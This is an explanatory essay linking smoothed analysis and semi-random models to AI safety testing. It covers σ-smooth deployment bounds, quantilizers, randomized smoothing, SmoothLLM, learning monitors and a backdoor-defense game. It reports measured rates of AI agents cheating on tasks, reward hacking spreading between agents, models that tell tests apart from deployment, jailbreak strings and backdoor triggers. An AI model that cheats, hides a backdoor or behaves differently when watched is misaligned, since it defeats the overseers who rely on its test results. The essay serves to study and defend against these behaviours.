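For 20 items and φ = 100, the limit is 40,001. The doubling example no longer works once noise is added. Scaled to fit between 0 and 1, its weights halve from 1/2 down to about a millionth, and 14 of the 20 are smaller than the width of the intervals they are now randomly drawn from.

The proof cuts the range of possible total weights, from 0 to n, into k thin slices. If the slices are thin enough, two different sets almost never fall into the same one, so counting undominated sets amounts to counting the slices that contain one. What remains is to show that any given slice is unlikely to contain one. Take three items:

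| Set | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Six of the eight sets are undominated. (A dominates B, and the pair A, C dominates the pair B, C.)

The most profitable set that weighs at most 0.65 is C, with profit 4. An undominated set in the slice from 0.65 to 0.65 + ε must have more profit than C, or C would dominate it. So the slice can contain an undominated set only if it contains the lightest set with a profit above 4, which is the pair A, B. This pair is heavier than C, so it must include an item that C lacks, such as B.

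Now suppose every weight except B's has been drawn. The best set without B that weighs at most 0.65 is C, whatever B weighs. The lightest set that includes B and has a profit above 4 is always the pair A, B, because B adds the same weight to every such set. The pair weighs 0.2 more than B, so its weight falls in the slice only if B's weight falls between 0.45 and 0.45 + ε. B's weight is drawn at random from an interval of length 1/φ, so the probability of this is at most φε.

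Any of the n items could be B, so the probability that the slice contains an undominated set is at most nφε. Each slice has width ε = n/k, so this bound equals n²φ/k. Adding it up over the k slices gives n²φ, and the extra 1 is for the empty set. The proof works because it adds up probabilities over n items, whereas adding them up over 2^n sets would give a useless bound.

The proof requires only that each weight have a probability density of at most φ, so the noise doesn't have to be uniform. Learning theorists limit their adversaries in a similar way when they assume a sigma-smooth distribution. The same bound holds if the adversary chooses the weights and the profits are random. We can show this by describing each set in terms of the items it leaves out. A good packing leaves out little profit and a lot of weight, so profit and weight swap roles in the proof.

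According to *Lower Bounds for the Smoothed Number of Pareto optimal Solutions* (2010), Beier and Vöcking's first bound on this number was of order n⁴φ, and Beier, Röglin and Vöcking lowered it to n²φ. Röglin reports that an adversary can force a number of that order, so the bound can be improved only by a constant factor. The expected running time of Nemhauser and Ullmann's algorithm is at most of order n³φ.

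### When bad inputs fill a region

Noise doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The problem is hard even when every distance is 1 or 2. If there are 100 cities and noise changes each distance by less than 1/200, a tour's total length changes by less than 1/2. Tours of different lengths originally differed by at least 1, so they stay in the same order, and the best tour for the noisy distances is also a best tour for the original ones. An algorithm that was fast on the noisy problem would therefore solve the original problem quickly too. Röglin turns this argument into a theorem that rules out polynomial smoothed complexity for a large class of such problems, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most researchers doubt.

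Knapsack problems are different because they are hard only when the numbers have many digits, and noise scrambles the later digits. *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010) describes a rule for problems in which each choice is yes or no. Such a problem is solvable in expected polynomial time under noise exactly when a randomised algorithm can solve it quickly in the worst case as long as the numbers are small. Researchers can therefore work out whether noise will help with a problem before analysing any particular algorithm for it.

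None of these papers discusses AI safety, but they suggest checking whether a known failure of an AI system persists when the prompt changes slightly. If the model still gives a harmful answer, the failure covers a region of similar prompts, and ordinary variation between users won't prevent it. If the failure disappears, few users will run into it by accident. However, a smoothed guarantee would not cover an attacker who has found the exact wording and sends it repeatedly, because nothing adds noise after the attacker chooses the prompt.

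### Is the noise realistic?

Spielman and Teng argued that real data contain noise, so an algorithm with low smoothed complexity should work well in practice. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to this argument for linear programs.

The first is that Gaussian noise makes every entry in the constraints non-zero. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of these entries are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables, so the theorem describes programs very different from real ones. Spielman and Teng recognised the problem and suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries. Bach and colleagues point out that the Klee-Minty cube is still a bad input under this kind of noise. Bland's rule depends only on whether a move improves the objective, and small changes to the various copies of ε don't affect that, so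 the bad inputs fill a region among programs with this pattern of zeros.

They also object that the theorem seems to get the effect of precision backwards. Its bound improves as the noise grows, but software manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible, since rounding can slow the solver down. This objection is weaker, because an upper bound that rises as the noise shrinks doesn't imply that the running time rises too.

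The third objection is that smoothed analysis adds independent noise to each entry, while real coefficients may depend on each other in ways that aren't visible from the numbers. One constraint in PILOT4, a standard test problem, has coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819 that look random. When researchers changed such coefficients independently by as little as 0.1%, the original solution missed the constraint's required value by an average of 150% of that value, so the coefficients must have been far more accurate than they looked.

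These objections don't affect Spielman and Teng's theorem, which shows that, for the shadow vertex rule, no bad region is large enough to contain most of the noise around any program. But the argument that noisy data leads to good performance in practice fails if real programs are sparse and their coefficients are exact. Röglin raises a related problem with the knapsack-style bounds. In a study of German train connections judged by travel time, fare and number of changes, no pair of stations had more than eight undominated connections, far fewer than theory suggests. Röglin suspects that the criteria are correlated, which the theory doesn't take into account.

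### Simplex by the book

Bach and colleagues propose an alternative called by-the-book analysis. Researchers study how people implement and use an algorithm, turn those observations into assumptions, and then prove a bound. For the simplex method, Bach and colleagues read textbooks, manuals and source code, and interviewed developers of commercial solvers.

They found that solvers don't satisfy constraints exactly. Most of those they examined allow violations of up to about one millionth by default. Solvers also add noise. The commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK perturb the problem in all their simplex codes by amounts proportional to this tolerance, and the open-source solver HiGHS perturbs the objective at the start of one version of the simplex method. Google's Glop can do the same, but doesn't by default. Developers knew from experience that these perturbations speed up the method, but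 little theory explained why.

The new theorem therefore leaves the constraint coefficients alone, zeros included, and has the solver loosen each limit by a small random amount. With tolerances τ for the constraints and τ′ for the objective, the expected number of moves is at most of order

$$d^{1.5}\,\ln n\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{\tau}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{d\,\kappa N\ln n}{\tau\,\tau'}\right)}$$

Here M is the average width of the set of permitted solutions, measured in random directions. N is an upper bound on the size of the objective, and κ measures how much rounding errors can grow. N and κ have little effect because they appear only inside the logarithm.

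The adversary can now choose any program, including the Klee-Minty cube, and the solver adds the noise after that choice. Anyone can check that the noise is there by reading the code. For AI systems that face attackers, adding noise this way looks more promising than hoping the inputs are already noisy, though it requires a task that tolerates small random changes. A linear program with a tolerance of one millionth can tolerate such changes, but it is harder to say what counts as a small change to an instruction in English.

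M is also measurable, and the authors estimated it on two collections of test problems. In the newer collection, most of the widths were below 100. In the older one, 18 of the 58 usable problems had widths above 10,000, and a few exceeded a million. The authors suspect the units in those problems were badly chosen but haven't confirmed it.

The bound is still far above what users see. For a program with 1,000 variables and 2,000 constraints, and with values the authors consider reasonable, their explicit formula for the main phase of the algorithm allows more than 20 trillion moves. If the number of moves grew in proportion to the program's size, we would expect thousands. The formula also implies that a tolerance 100 times smaller could make the method about 10 times slower, but the authors know of no reports of an effect that large.

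They acknowledge the other gaps. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a version of the shadow vertex rule, which solvers seldom use. Nobody has a comparable proof for the steepest-edge rule, the most common choice in practice. They also departed from their own method by adopting M only after starting the proof, because it gave a better bound than the measure they had planned to use. They then checked M against the test problems, which earlier analyses had not done for σ.

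## How far do safety test results carry over to deployment?

In the knapsack theorem, the adversary could choose a distribution for each weight, provided that its density never exceeded φ. A similar limit lets developers draw conclusions about deployment from a safety test. Suppose testers draw their cases from one distribution and real use produces cases from another. Deployment is σ-smooth relative to the test if every event E satisfies

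$$P_{\text{deploy}}(E)\ \le\ \frac{P_{\text{test}}(E)}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1, not a noise level as in the simplex theorem. If σ is 1, the two distributions are identical. If σ is 0.001, no event can be more than 1,000 times as common in deployment as in the test. If E is the event that the system fails, we get the basic bound that the failure rate in deployment is at most the failure rate in the test divided by σ.

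Nobody has to know which cases cause the failures, but the system must respond to a given case the same way in the test and in deployment, and every kind of case that occurs in deployment must have had some chance of occurring in the test. If a model can tell the test from deployment, it has found some feature that only deployment has, and then no σ above zero is small enough.

Suppose a system passes 300,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^300,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1 in 100,000. So 1 in 100,000 is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate for the test distribution. With σ = 0.001, the bound for deployment is 1,000 times higher, or 1 in 100. At a million requests a day, the test bound allows up to 10 failures a day, and the deployment bound allows up to 10,000. To lower the deployment bound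 to 1 in 100,000, the testers would need 300 million tests without a failure.

No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because deployment might make every failure 1,000 times as common. If some failures do more harm than others, the worst σ-smooth deployment makes the most harmful cases as common as σ-smoothness allows. Its expected harm is therefore the average harm over the most harmful σ share of the test distribution. Testers with 300,000 results and σ = 0.001 can estimate it by averaging the harm in the 300 worst.

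Selection is one source of such a shift. Suppose someone draws N cases from the test distribution and keeps the most damaging one. That case can be a failure only if at least one of the N is, so the probability of failure is at most N times the original rate. The same bound holds for any other event and any other way of choosing, so the distribution of the chosen case is 1/N-smooth. For example, if a system fails on one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, an attacker who draws 1,000 of them and chooses one gets a failure at most 1% of the time. The bound does not cover an attacker who writes prompts unlike any in the test.

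### What a cheating rate of 0.8% guarantees

Measured failure rates for current AI agents are much higher than 1 in 100,000. A benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. As of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, 0.8% of runs. If deployment might make the situations in which Astra cheats 125 times as common as in the test, the upper bound on its cheating rate in deployment is 125 times 0.8%, or 100%, which is uninformative.

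The tracker's figure is the mean of 25 scenarios. If all of Astra's cheating happened in one of them, a customer who used the agent only for that kind of work would see it cheat in 20% of runs. No mixture of the 25 scenarios can produce a higher rate, because none can make a scenario more than 25 times as common as it is in the benchmark. The factor of 125 becomes a concern when customers bring tasks that resemble no scenario in the benchmark, or only a rare variant of one.

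The measured rate is itself uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times and that the confidence intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the interval extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. Measured rates can also be too low. When the UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, it treated the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may have missed some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of the cheating, a measured 0.8% means a true rate of 1%, and a factor of 100 then raises the bound to 100%, which makes it uninformative.

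Some deployment conditions never occur in testing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted. A benchmark of solo agents gives this situation probability zero, so its results put no limit on how often agents cheat in teams.

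Testers can fix this by including the condition in the test, even if they don't know how common it will be in deployment. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a tenth of the agents in a test have a cheating neighbour, the test finds that 6.2% of agents cheat. If half of the agents in deployment have one, the condition is five times as common as in the test, so the bound on the cheating rate is five times 6.2%, or 31%. The true rate would be 23%. This calculation assumes that the share of agents with a cheating neighbour stays fixed, but in a real network each agent that cheats exposes its neighbours, so σ can shrink as the system runs.

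The bound is therefore only as reliable as the argument for the chosen value of σ. Developers can try to enforce a limit on the shift, create one by adding noise, or measure how failures are spread among similar cases.

### Limiting how far a system can depart from human choices

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers enforce smoothness on the actions of an AI system. Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *New paper* (MIRI, 2015) summarises the work. A designer starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The system ranks these actions by expected utility. An ordinary maximiser would take the top one, but a q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, such as the top 1% when q = 0.01.

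Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, and every other action becomes impossible. The quantilizer's behaviour is therefore q-smooth relative to γ. For any cost c that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)]\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(a)]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know c. Among all strategies that meet this limit for every possible cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, for the same reason that the basic bound is tight. No action can receive more than 1/q times its base probability, so the best strategy gives that much to the highest-utility actions until the probabilities add up to 1.

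It may seem odd to trust γ when people make mistakes too. *when to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures in a reward function, but these should not be the same mistakes that the teacher often makes. Human behaviour then has a low average hidden cost, and the designer can choose q by weighing that cost against the utility the system can see. The numbers in this example are invented:

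| q | Average visible utility | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate people) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

Optimising harder raises the visible score in every row, but the guarantee is best at q = 0.1. Keeping q large enough for a useful guarantee also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If only one human plan in a million would solve some scientific problem, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find such a plan reliably, which raises the cost bound a millionfold.

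MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Their guarantee can break down when a system makes many choices in a row. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it was under γ, so over ten choices a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Disasters that require a series of coordinated steps people would almost never take in that order are then no longer improbable. Applying the quantilizer once to entire ten-step plans limits the increase for any plan to a factor of 10 again, but the system can't revise its plan as freely in response to events.

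Developers approximate quantilization when they generate N answers from a model and release the one with the highest score from a scoring program. By the selection argument, harmful answers are then at most N times as common as in the original model. This bound limits the damage from a bad scoring program, but it doesn't limit what users type.

### Adding noise after the attacker has moved

Randomised smoothing deals with hostile inputs, mainly to image classifiers. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved a guarantee against such attacks. Their method adds bell-curve noise of standard deviation s to every number in the image, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. If a noisy copy receives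 that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change of total length less than

$$R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 99% gives 2.33. R is the certified radius, and with s = 0.5 it comes to 1.16.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered image. Suppose 1% of the noisy copies of the original get a wrong answer. If the attacker moves the image by a distance s, that share can rise to at most 9%. At 2s it can reach 37%, and at 2.33s it can reach 50%, where the majority may change. The two noise distributions are not strictly σ-smooth relative to each other, since the ratio between two bell curves has no upper limit far out in the tails, but this matters only for rare events.

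Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection, against changes of length up to 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image-generating network, before classifying the images. A change of length 0.5 is small. In an image of about 150,000 numbers, it allows an attacker to shift every number by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Adding more noise extends the certificates to larger changes but makes the images harder to recognise. Each certificate also requires running the classifier thousands of times.

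The proof holds however the attacker found the altered image, because the noise is added after the attack, as it is in simplex solvers. Robey and colleagues tried the idea on prompts in *SmoothLLM* (2023) by altering random characters in copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote over the responses. This worked well against attacks that append a tuned string of gibberish. It gives less protection against harmful requests written in persuasive ordinary English, because they still make sense with a few typos.

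### Testing close variants of a question

Developers who can't control a model's inputs can still look at how its failures are distributed among similar cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 models with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. The variants change the original's wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

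The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, the models' average fell to 85.8%. Yet in every family, these models could answer correctly at least once in four attempts.

These figures allow a rough calculation that Kelly and colleagues don't make. With an average failure rate of 3%, at least 14.2% of families must contain some failures, or the consistency score would be higher. The average failure rate within those families is therefore at most 3% divided by 0.142, or about 21%. Someone whose questions all came from those families would see at most about seven times the overall failure rate. If the failures had instead been concentrated in 3% of the families, every answer that person saw would have been wrong.

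The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because each original question was included only if at least one of five earlier models failed it in four tries. This kind of selection is useful in a safety test because it oversamples difficult cases, so they are less likely to be much more common in deployment than in the test. This allows a larger σ.

Testing variants shows how failures are spread, but doesn't measure σ. To estimate σ, developers could sort prompts into categories and compare the test with records of real use. If 0.5% of test prompts and 10% of real ones concern medicine doses, σ is at most 0.05. A narrower category, such as doses for infants, might have increased by a larger factor, so these comparisons can only show that a claimed σ is too high. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* suggests getting help from the system under test. If researchers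 could extract from an AI the contexts in which it would behave maliciously, they could build training data that more closely resembles deployment. AISI lists this as an open problem.

### Learning while the adversary watches

So far the system has stayed fixed while the inputs changed. A system that learns during deployment can adapt, and a smoothness assumption then makes a very large difference. Suppose a monitor gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and has to learn the threshold above which requests are harmful. In each round it scores a request, predicts "harmful" or "harmless", and then receives the correct label.

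An unrestricted adversary can make the monitor wrong every time. It starts with a score of 1/2 and declares the monitor's prediction wrong, whatever it is. If the right answer is then "harmless", the threshold must lie above 1/2, so the adversary's next score is 3/4. Otherwise it is 1/4. Each round halves the interval in which the threshold could lie, but some threshold always fits all the answers so far. Yet the rules have a VC dimension of only 1, and a few thousand independent examples would be enough to learn the threshold quite accurately.

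Learning theorists use the Littlestone dimension to measure what such an adversary can do. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, describe it as the depth of the largest complete tree of questions on which the adversary can force a mistake at every level. It is infinite for thresholds on a line. Spelda and Stritecky model a language model's replies to restricted requests as a learning problem of this kind. They point out that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension in general, and conclude that a model's mistakes may be unpredictable for attackers as well as developers. This is only limited reassurance, since attackers can try prompts until one works without computing a worst-case number of mistakes.

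Now require the adversary to draw each score from a distribution that is σ-smooth relative to the uniform one. It can still change the distribution after every round, in response to everything the monitor has done. The monitor predicts as if the threshold were in the middle of the interval that remains possible. It can err only when a score lands inside that interval, and each error at least halves the interval. After m errors the interval has length at most 2⁻ᵐ, and the chance of another error in any given round is at most 2⁻ᵐ/σ. Over T rounds the expected number of errors is therefore at most

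$$\lceil \log_2(T/\sigma)\rceil+1$$

For a million rounds and σ = 0.001, that is 31 errors. The unrestricted adversary could force a million.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) proves a much more general result, which covers any class of rules with finite VC dimension d and doesn't assume that any rule in the class is always right. Against a σ-smooth adversary, regret (the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight) grows roughly like √(T·d·ln(1/σ)), leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and the same T and σ, this formula gives about 2,600 extra mistakes, or 0.26% of rounds.

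The proof shows that the adversary is again, in effect, choosing among random samples. A σ-smooth draw is almost equivalent to taking k independent draws from the reference distribution and picking one of them. This simulation fails with probability at most (1 − σ)^k. For σ = 0.001 and k = 21,000, the chance of even one failure in a million rounds is below 1 in 1,000. The adversary has to choose from a random collection instead of aiming at any point on the line, so it can't keep finding points in an interval that has become extremely narrow.

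### When only the average matters

Both calculations assume that the learner finds out the right answer after every round and can survive being wrong. Christiano built a research problem around this condition. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system.

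In his formal version, ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions the AI makes before training catches up with new data. Over T decisions, the aim is to lose no more than

$$O\!\left(\rho\,k\sqrt{T}\right)$$

compared with an aligned model. Divided by T, the average loss per decision is of order ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system stays in use. Suppose k is 1,000 and the constant factor is 1. After a million decisions the bound on the average loss is still ρ, so it guarantees nothing. After 100 million decisions it is a tenth of ρ, and after 10 billion a hundredth.

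Christiano's setting doesn't require deployment data to resemble past data. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it, and the stakes are low enough for people to absorb the damage. The remaining difficulty is mostly finding a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. Christiano concedes that the √T bound is a theorem only for convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and that neural networks' losses aren't convex. He expects networks to behave similarly anyway, and says the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with that.

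A situation can be dangerous even when each decision in it has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do great damage there if people couldn't understand what the steps were leading to, because they wouldn't know which decisions to correct.

The guarantee becomes useless if one decision can do irreversible harm, because ρ is then as large as everything at stake. AISI makes the same point about training on deployment data, which limits average regret but still allows single errors. One question in the agenda is whether a system could do something like this training on candidate actions before it carries any of them out. Another proposal is to let the system decline cases it is unsure about. That lowers the risk of a disastrous answer, but the overseers then see fewer of the system's responses to hard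 cases, which they most need to learn from.

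## What if the adversary controls only part of the problem?

A σ-smooth adversary controls how often each case comes up. In a semi-random model, some parts of an instance are random and the adversary chooses the rest. Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer introduced such models in 1995 for colouring problems. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian later adapted them to other graph problems, including finding a planted clique.

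The points of a graph are called vertices, and a clique is a group of vertices with an edge between every pair. To build a planted clique problem, we flip a coin for each pair of n vertices and add an edge on heads. We then pick k vertices at random and add every missing edge between them. The algorithm receives only the finished graph and has to find those k vertices.

### Finding the clique by counting edges

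With 10,000 vertices and a clique of 800, a vertex outside the clique has a degree (number of edges) of about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A clique member has edges to all 799 other members and to about half of the 9,200 outsiders, so its degree is about 5,400. The difference of 400 is eight standard deviations, so an algorithm that lists the 800 vertices with the highest degrees will usually find the clique exactly.

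Suppose an adversary can delete edges between the clique and the outsiders. These deletions leave the clique intact and cannot create a larger one. Deleting about 440 such edges per member, or 1.4% of all edges in the graph, gives members and outsiders the same average degree. If the adversary deletes every edge between the two groups, the clique is disconnected from the rest of the graph and easy to spot, but the algorithm lists 800 outsiders instead because each member now has a degree of only 799.

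Theorists call this adversary monotone because its changes all seem to make the planted answer stand out more. According to Feige's *Introduction to Semi-Random Models*, it can also make spectral algorithms fail, though they are more powerful. These algorithms look for the clique in the eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every edge and a 0 for every missing one. When the rest of the graph is purely random, they find planted cliques as small as a constant multiple of √n (√n is 100 here). Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for much smaller cliques, although a clique of more than about 27 vertices is unlikely to arise by chance.

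### Methods that the adversary can't mislead

Blum and Spencer's colouring algorithm still works against a monotone adversary. The task is to give each vertex one of three colours so that no edge connects two vertices of the same colour. Suppose an edge connects vertices a and b, and vertices u and v each have edges to both. Then a and b need different colours, so u and v must both take the third. The algorithm merges u and v into one vertex and repeats this step until, if all goes well, only a triangle is left. The adversary may add any edge that respects the hidden colouring, but extra edges only create more opportunities to merge. So if the algorithm succeeds on the random graph, it also succeeds on the altered one.

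For cliques, Feige and Robert Krauthgamer used semidefinite programming to efficiently compute a number ϑ that is never smaller than the size of the largest clique. If k is at least some constant multiple of √n, then with high probability ϑ is exactly k in the random graph. Deleting an edge can't raise ϑ, and ϑ can't fall below k while the clique is there, so it still equals k after the adversary's deletions. To test a vertex, the algorithm removes it and computes ϑ again. The result is k − 1 if the vertex belonged to the clique and k if it didn't. Finding that ϑ equals k also proves that no larger clique exists.

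### Decoy cliques

Feige and Kilian's stronger adversary chooses all the edges among the outsiders after seeing the random edges between them and the clique. In the example, it could build 11 more cliques of 800, and no algorithm could tell which one was planted. The algorithm therefore has to produce a short list of cliques that includes the planted one. In *Does robustness imply tractability?* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt defends this model by arguing that real networks typically contain many dense groups, whereas a monotone adversary can only produce graphs with a single large clique. Steinhardt also proved that if k is much smaller than √n, no algorithm can produce such a list, however long it runs.

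*Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) came close to this limit with a simple algorithm. It represents each vertex by a list of 10,000 numbers, with +1 for each vertex it shares an edge with and −1 for each other vertex. It then multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For two clique members, the 800 clique entries contribute about 800 and the rest is random, so the total is 800 give or take 100. For a member and an outsider, the total would normally be close to zero, but the adversary can choose the outsider's edges so that they imitate those of some members. It can't imitate many members at once, because the members' edges to outsiders are random.

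The algorithm uses this by picking three vertices at random, multiplying their lists and comparing the product with every vertex's list. The adversary can interfere with only a small share of the triples because there are so many. In the example, about one triple in 2,000 lies entirely inside the clique. Most of those triples identify the clique almost exactly, and a clean-up step corrects the remaining errors.

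Błasiok and colleagues' analysis needs k to be of order √n(log n)². Guruswami and Wang (2025), in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, lowered this to √(n log n) for the same algorithm. The logarithms matter when we compare these bounds with the first semidefinite programs for this problem, which needed k to be about n^(2/3). If we ignore constant factors, √n(log n)² is smaller than n^(2/3) only for graphs with more than about 10²⁰ vertices, but √(n log n) is smaller from about 100 vertices. Buhai, Kothari and Steurer had already replaced the exponent 2/3 with any number above 1/2, but the running time of their semidefinite program grows rapidly as that number approaches 1/2.

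The proof works only if the edges between the clique and the other vertices stay random, so it doesn't cover the adversary who hid the clique by deleting such edges. Some of the earlier semidefinite programs tolerate both kinds of interference, though.

### When help makes a problem harder

In community detection, people belong to two groups of roughly equal size, and links within a group are more common than links between groups. An algorithm sees only the links and has to sort people into groups better than guessing would. Suppose each person has d links on average, and a fraction ε of them go to the other group. If the links are otherwise random, the task is possible exactly when

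$$d\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2>1$$

With four links per person, fewer than a quarter of them may go to the other group.

Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015), in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, let a monotone adversary add links within groups and delete links between them. They proved that for every d above 1 there are values of ε at which the random problem is solvable but no method can solve the altered one. Their adversary mainly finds people who have exactly two links, both to the other group, and deletes those links. Each link is misleading by itself, but together they correctly suggest that the people at the two ends belong to the same group. With ε at a quarter, the ends of such two-link chains are in the same group 62.5% of the time, compared with 60% among the chains that survive the adversary. Near the threshold, losing that evidence is enough to make the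 problem unsolvable.

A semidefinite program still works in their model if the left side of the inequality exceeds some larger constant and people have enough links within their own group. Moitra and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a related problem, where a label passes down a family tree with occasional errors and the task is to guess the ancestor's label from the labels of the last generation. A single majority vote among the last generation works all the way to the threshold. Taking majority votes generation by generation stops working before the threshold but withstands a powerful adversary, which may explain why practitioners use it.

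An adversary that can make any changes it likes, but only a few, can do less damage than one that can make unlimited helpful changes. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (Hopkins, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy, at every setting above the threshold, while an adversary adds or deletes a small constant fraction of the links. That fraction may have to be smaller the closer the algorithm gets to the optimum.

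The adversary can make some planted structures impossible to detect reliably. A star, for example, is one vertex with edges to many others. In a random graph of 1,200 vertices, each vertex has about 600 edges, so it is already the centre of a star with 300 points. Planting another such star only raises the degree of its centre by about 150. In *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models*, Elimelech and Huleihel (2025) simulated an adversary that deleted each edge outside the star with probability one third. A test based on the highest degree worked well without the adversary but did about as well as a coin flip with it. They also proved that no test can reliably detect stars that are much smaller than the graph. For cliques, the same adversary doesn't make detection any harder if computing time is unlimited.

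Degree counting fails because high degrees are a side effect of how the test graphs are made. Feige compares relying on such side effects to over-fitting. Detectors of bad behaviour in AI systems could have the same weakness, although the theorems above concern only graphs. Suppose researchers hide a harmful behaviour in a model and trigger it with an odd string of characters. A detector might score well by flagging odd strings. A semi-random test would keep the hidden behaviour but let an opponent rewrite everything else that distinguishes the triggering prompts from ordinary ones.

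### A backdoor with a random trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on almost all others. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker controls nearly everything except the trigger. The models in this game are functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to some class ℱ, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

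1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from ℱ.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from ℱ. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D.

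The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The guarantee is therefore worst-case for D, f and f* but average-case for the trigger.

The order of moves can determine whether the defender succeeds. Suppose each function in ℱ returns 1 on a single password and 0 on everything else. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x*, they could make x* the password of f and give f* some other random password. The defender would then always see a function with a random password and an unrelated input on which it returns 0, and could do no better than guess at random. Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses f first, and a random trigger is almost certainly not its password. In that case f returns 0 on the trigger, so f* must return 1, which means x* is the password of f*. The defender can therefore flag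 the input whenever it is the password of the function they are given.

An attacker who could choose the trigger would also win, by finding two functions that agree on most inputs and picking an input on which they differ. Either function could then be the original.

### Learning what the original would have answered

Christiano and colleagues show that if the defender has unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

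$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where d is the VC dimension of ℱ, the measure of richness from learning theory, and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can be highly confident only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

To see why, suppose d is 100 and ε is 1/100. There are 100 inputs on which ℱ can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker makes D uniform over them, starts with a random pattern, and reverses the answer on the trigger. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender can learn nothing from it.

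If ε is one in a million, the defender can win by working out what f would output on the given input. The defender draws about 200,000 inputs, labels them with the function it was given, and uses them to predict the output on the given input. The chance that any of these samples falls where f and f* disagree is at most one in five. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the result differs from the function's actual output. With enough repetitions, this strategy fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

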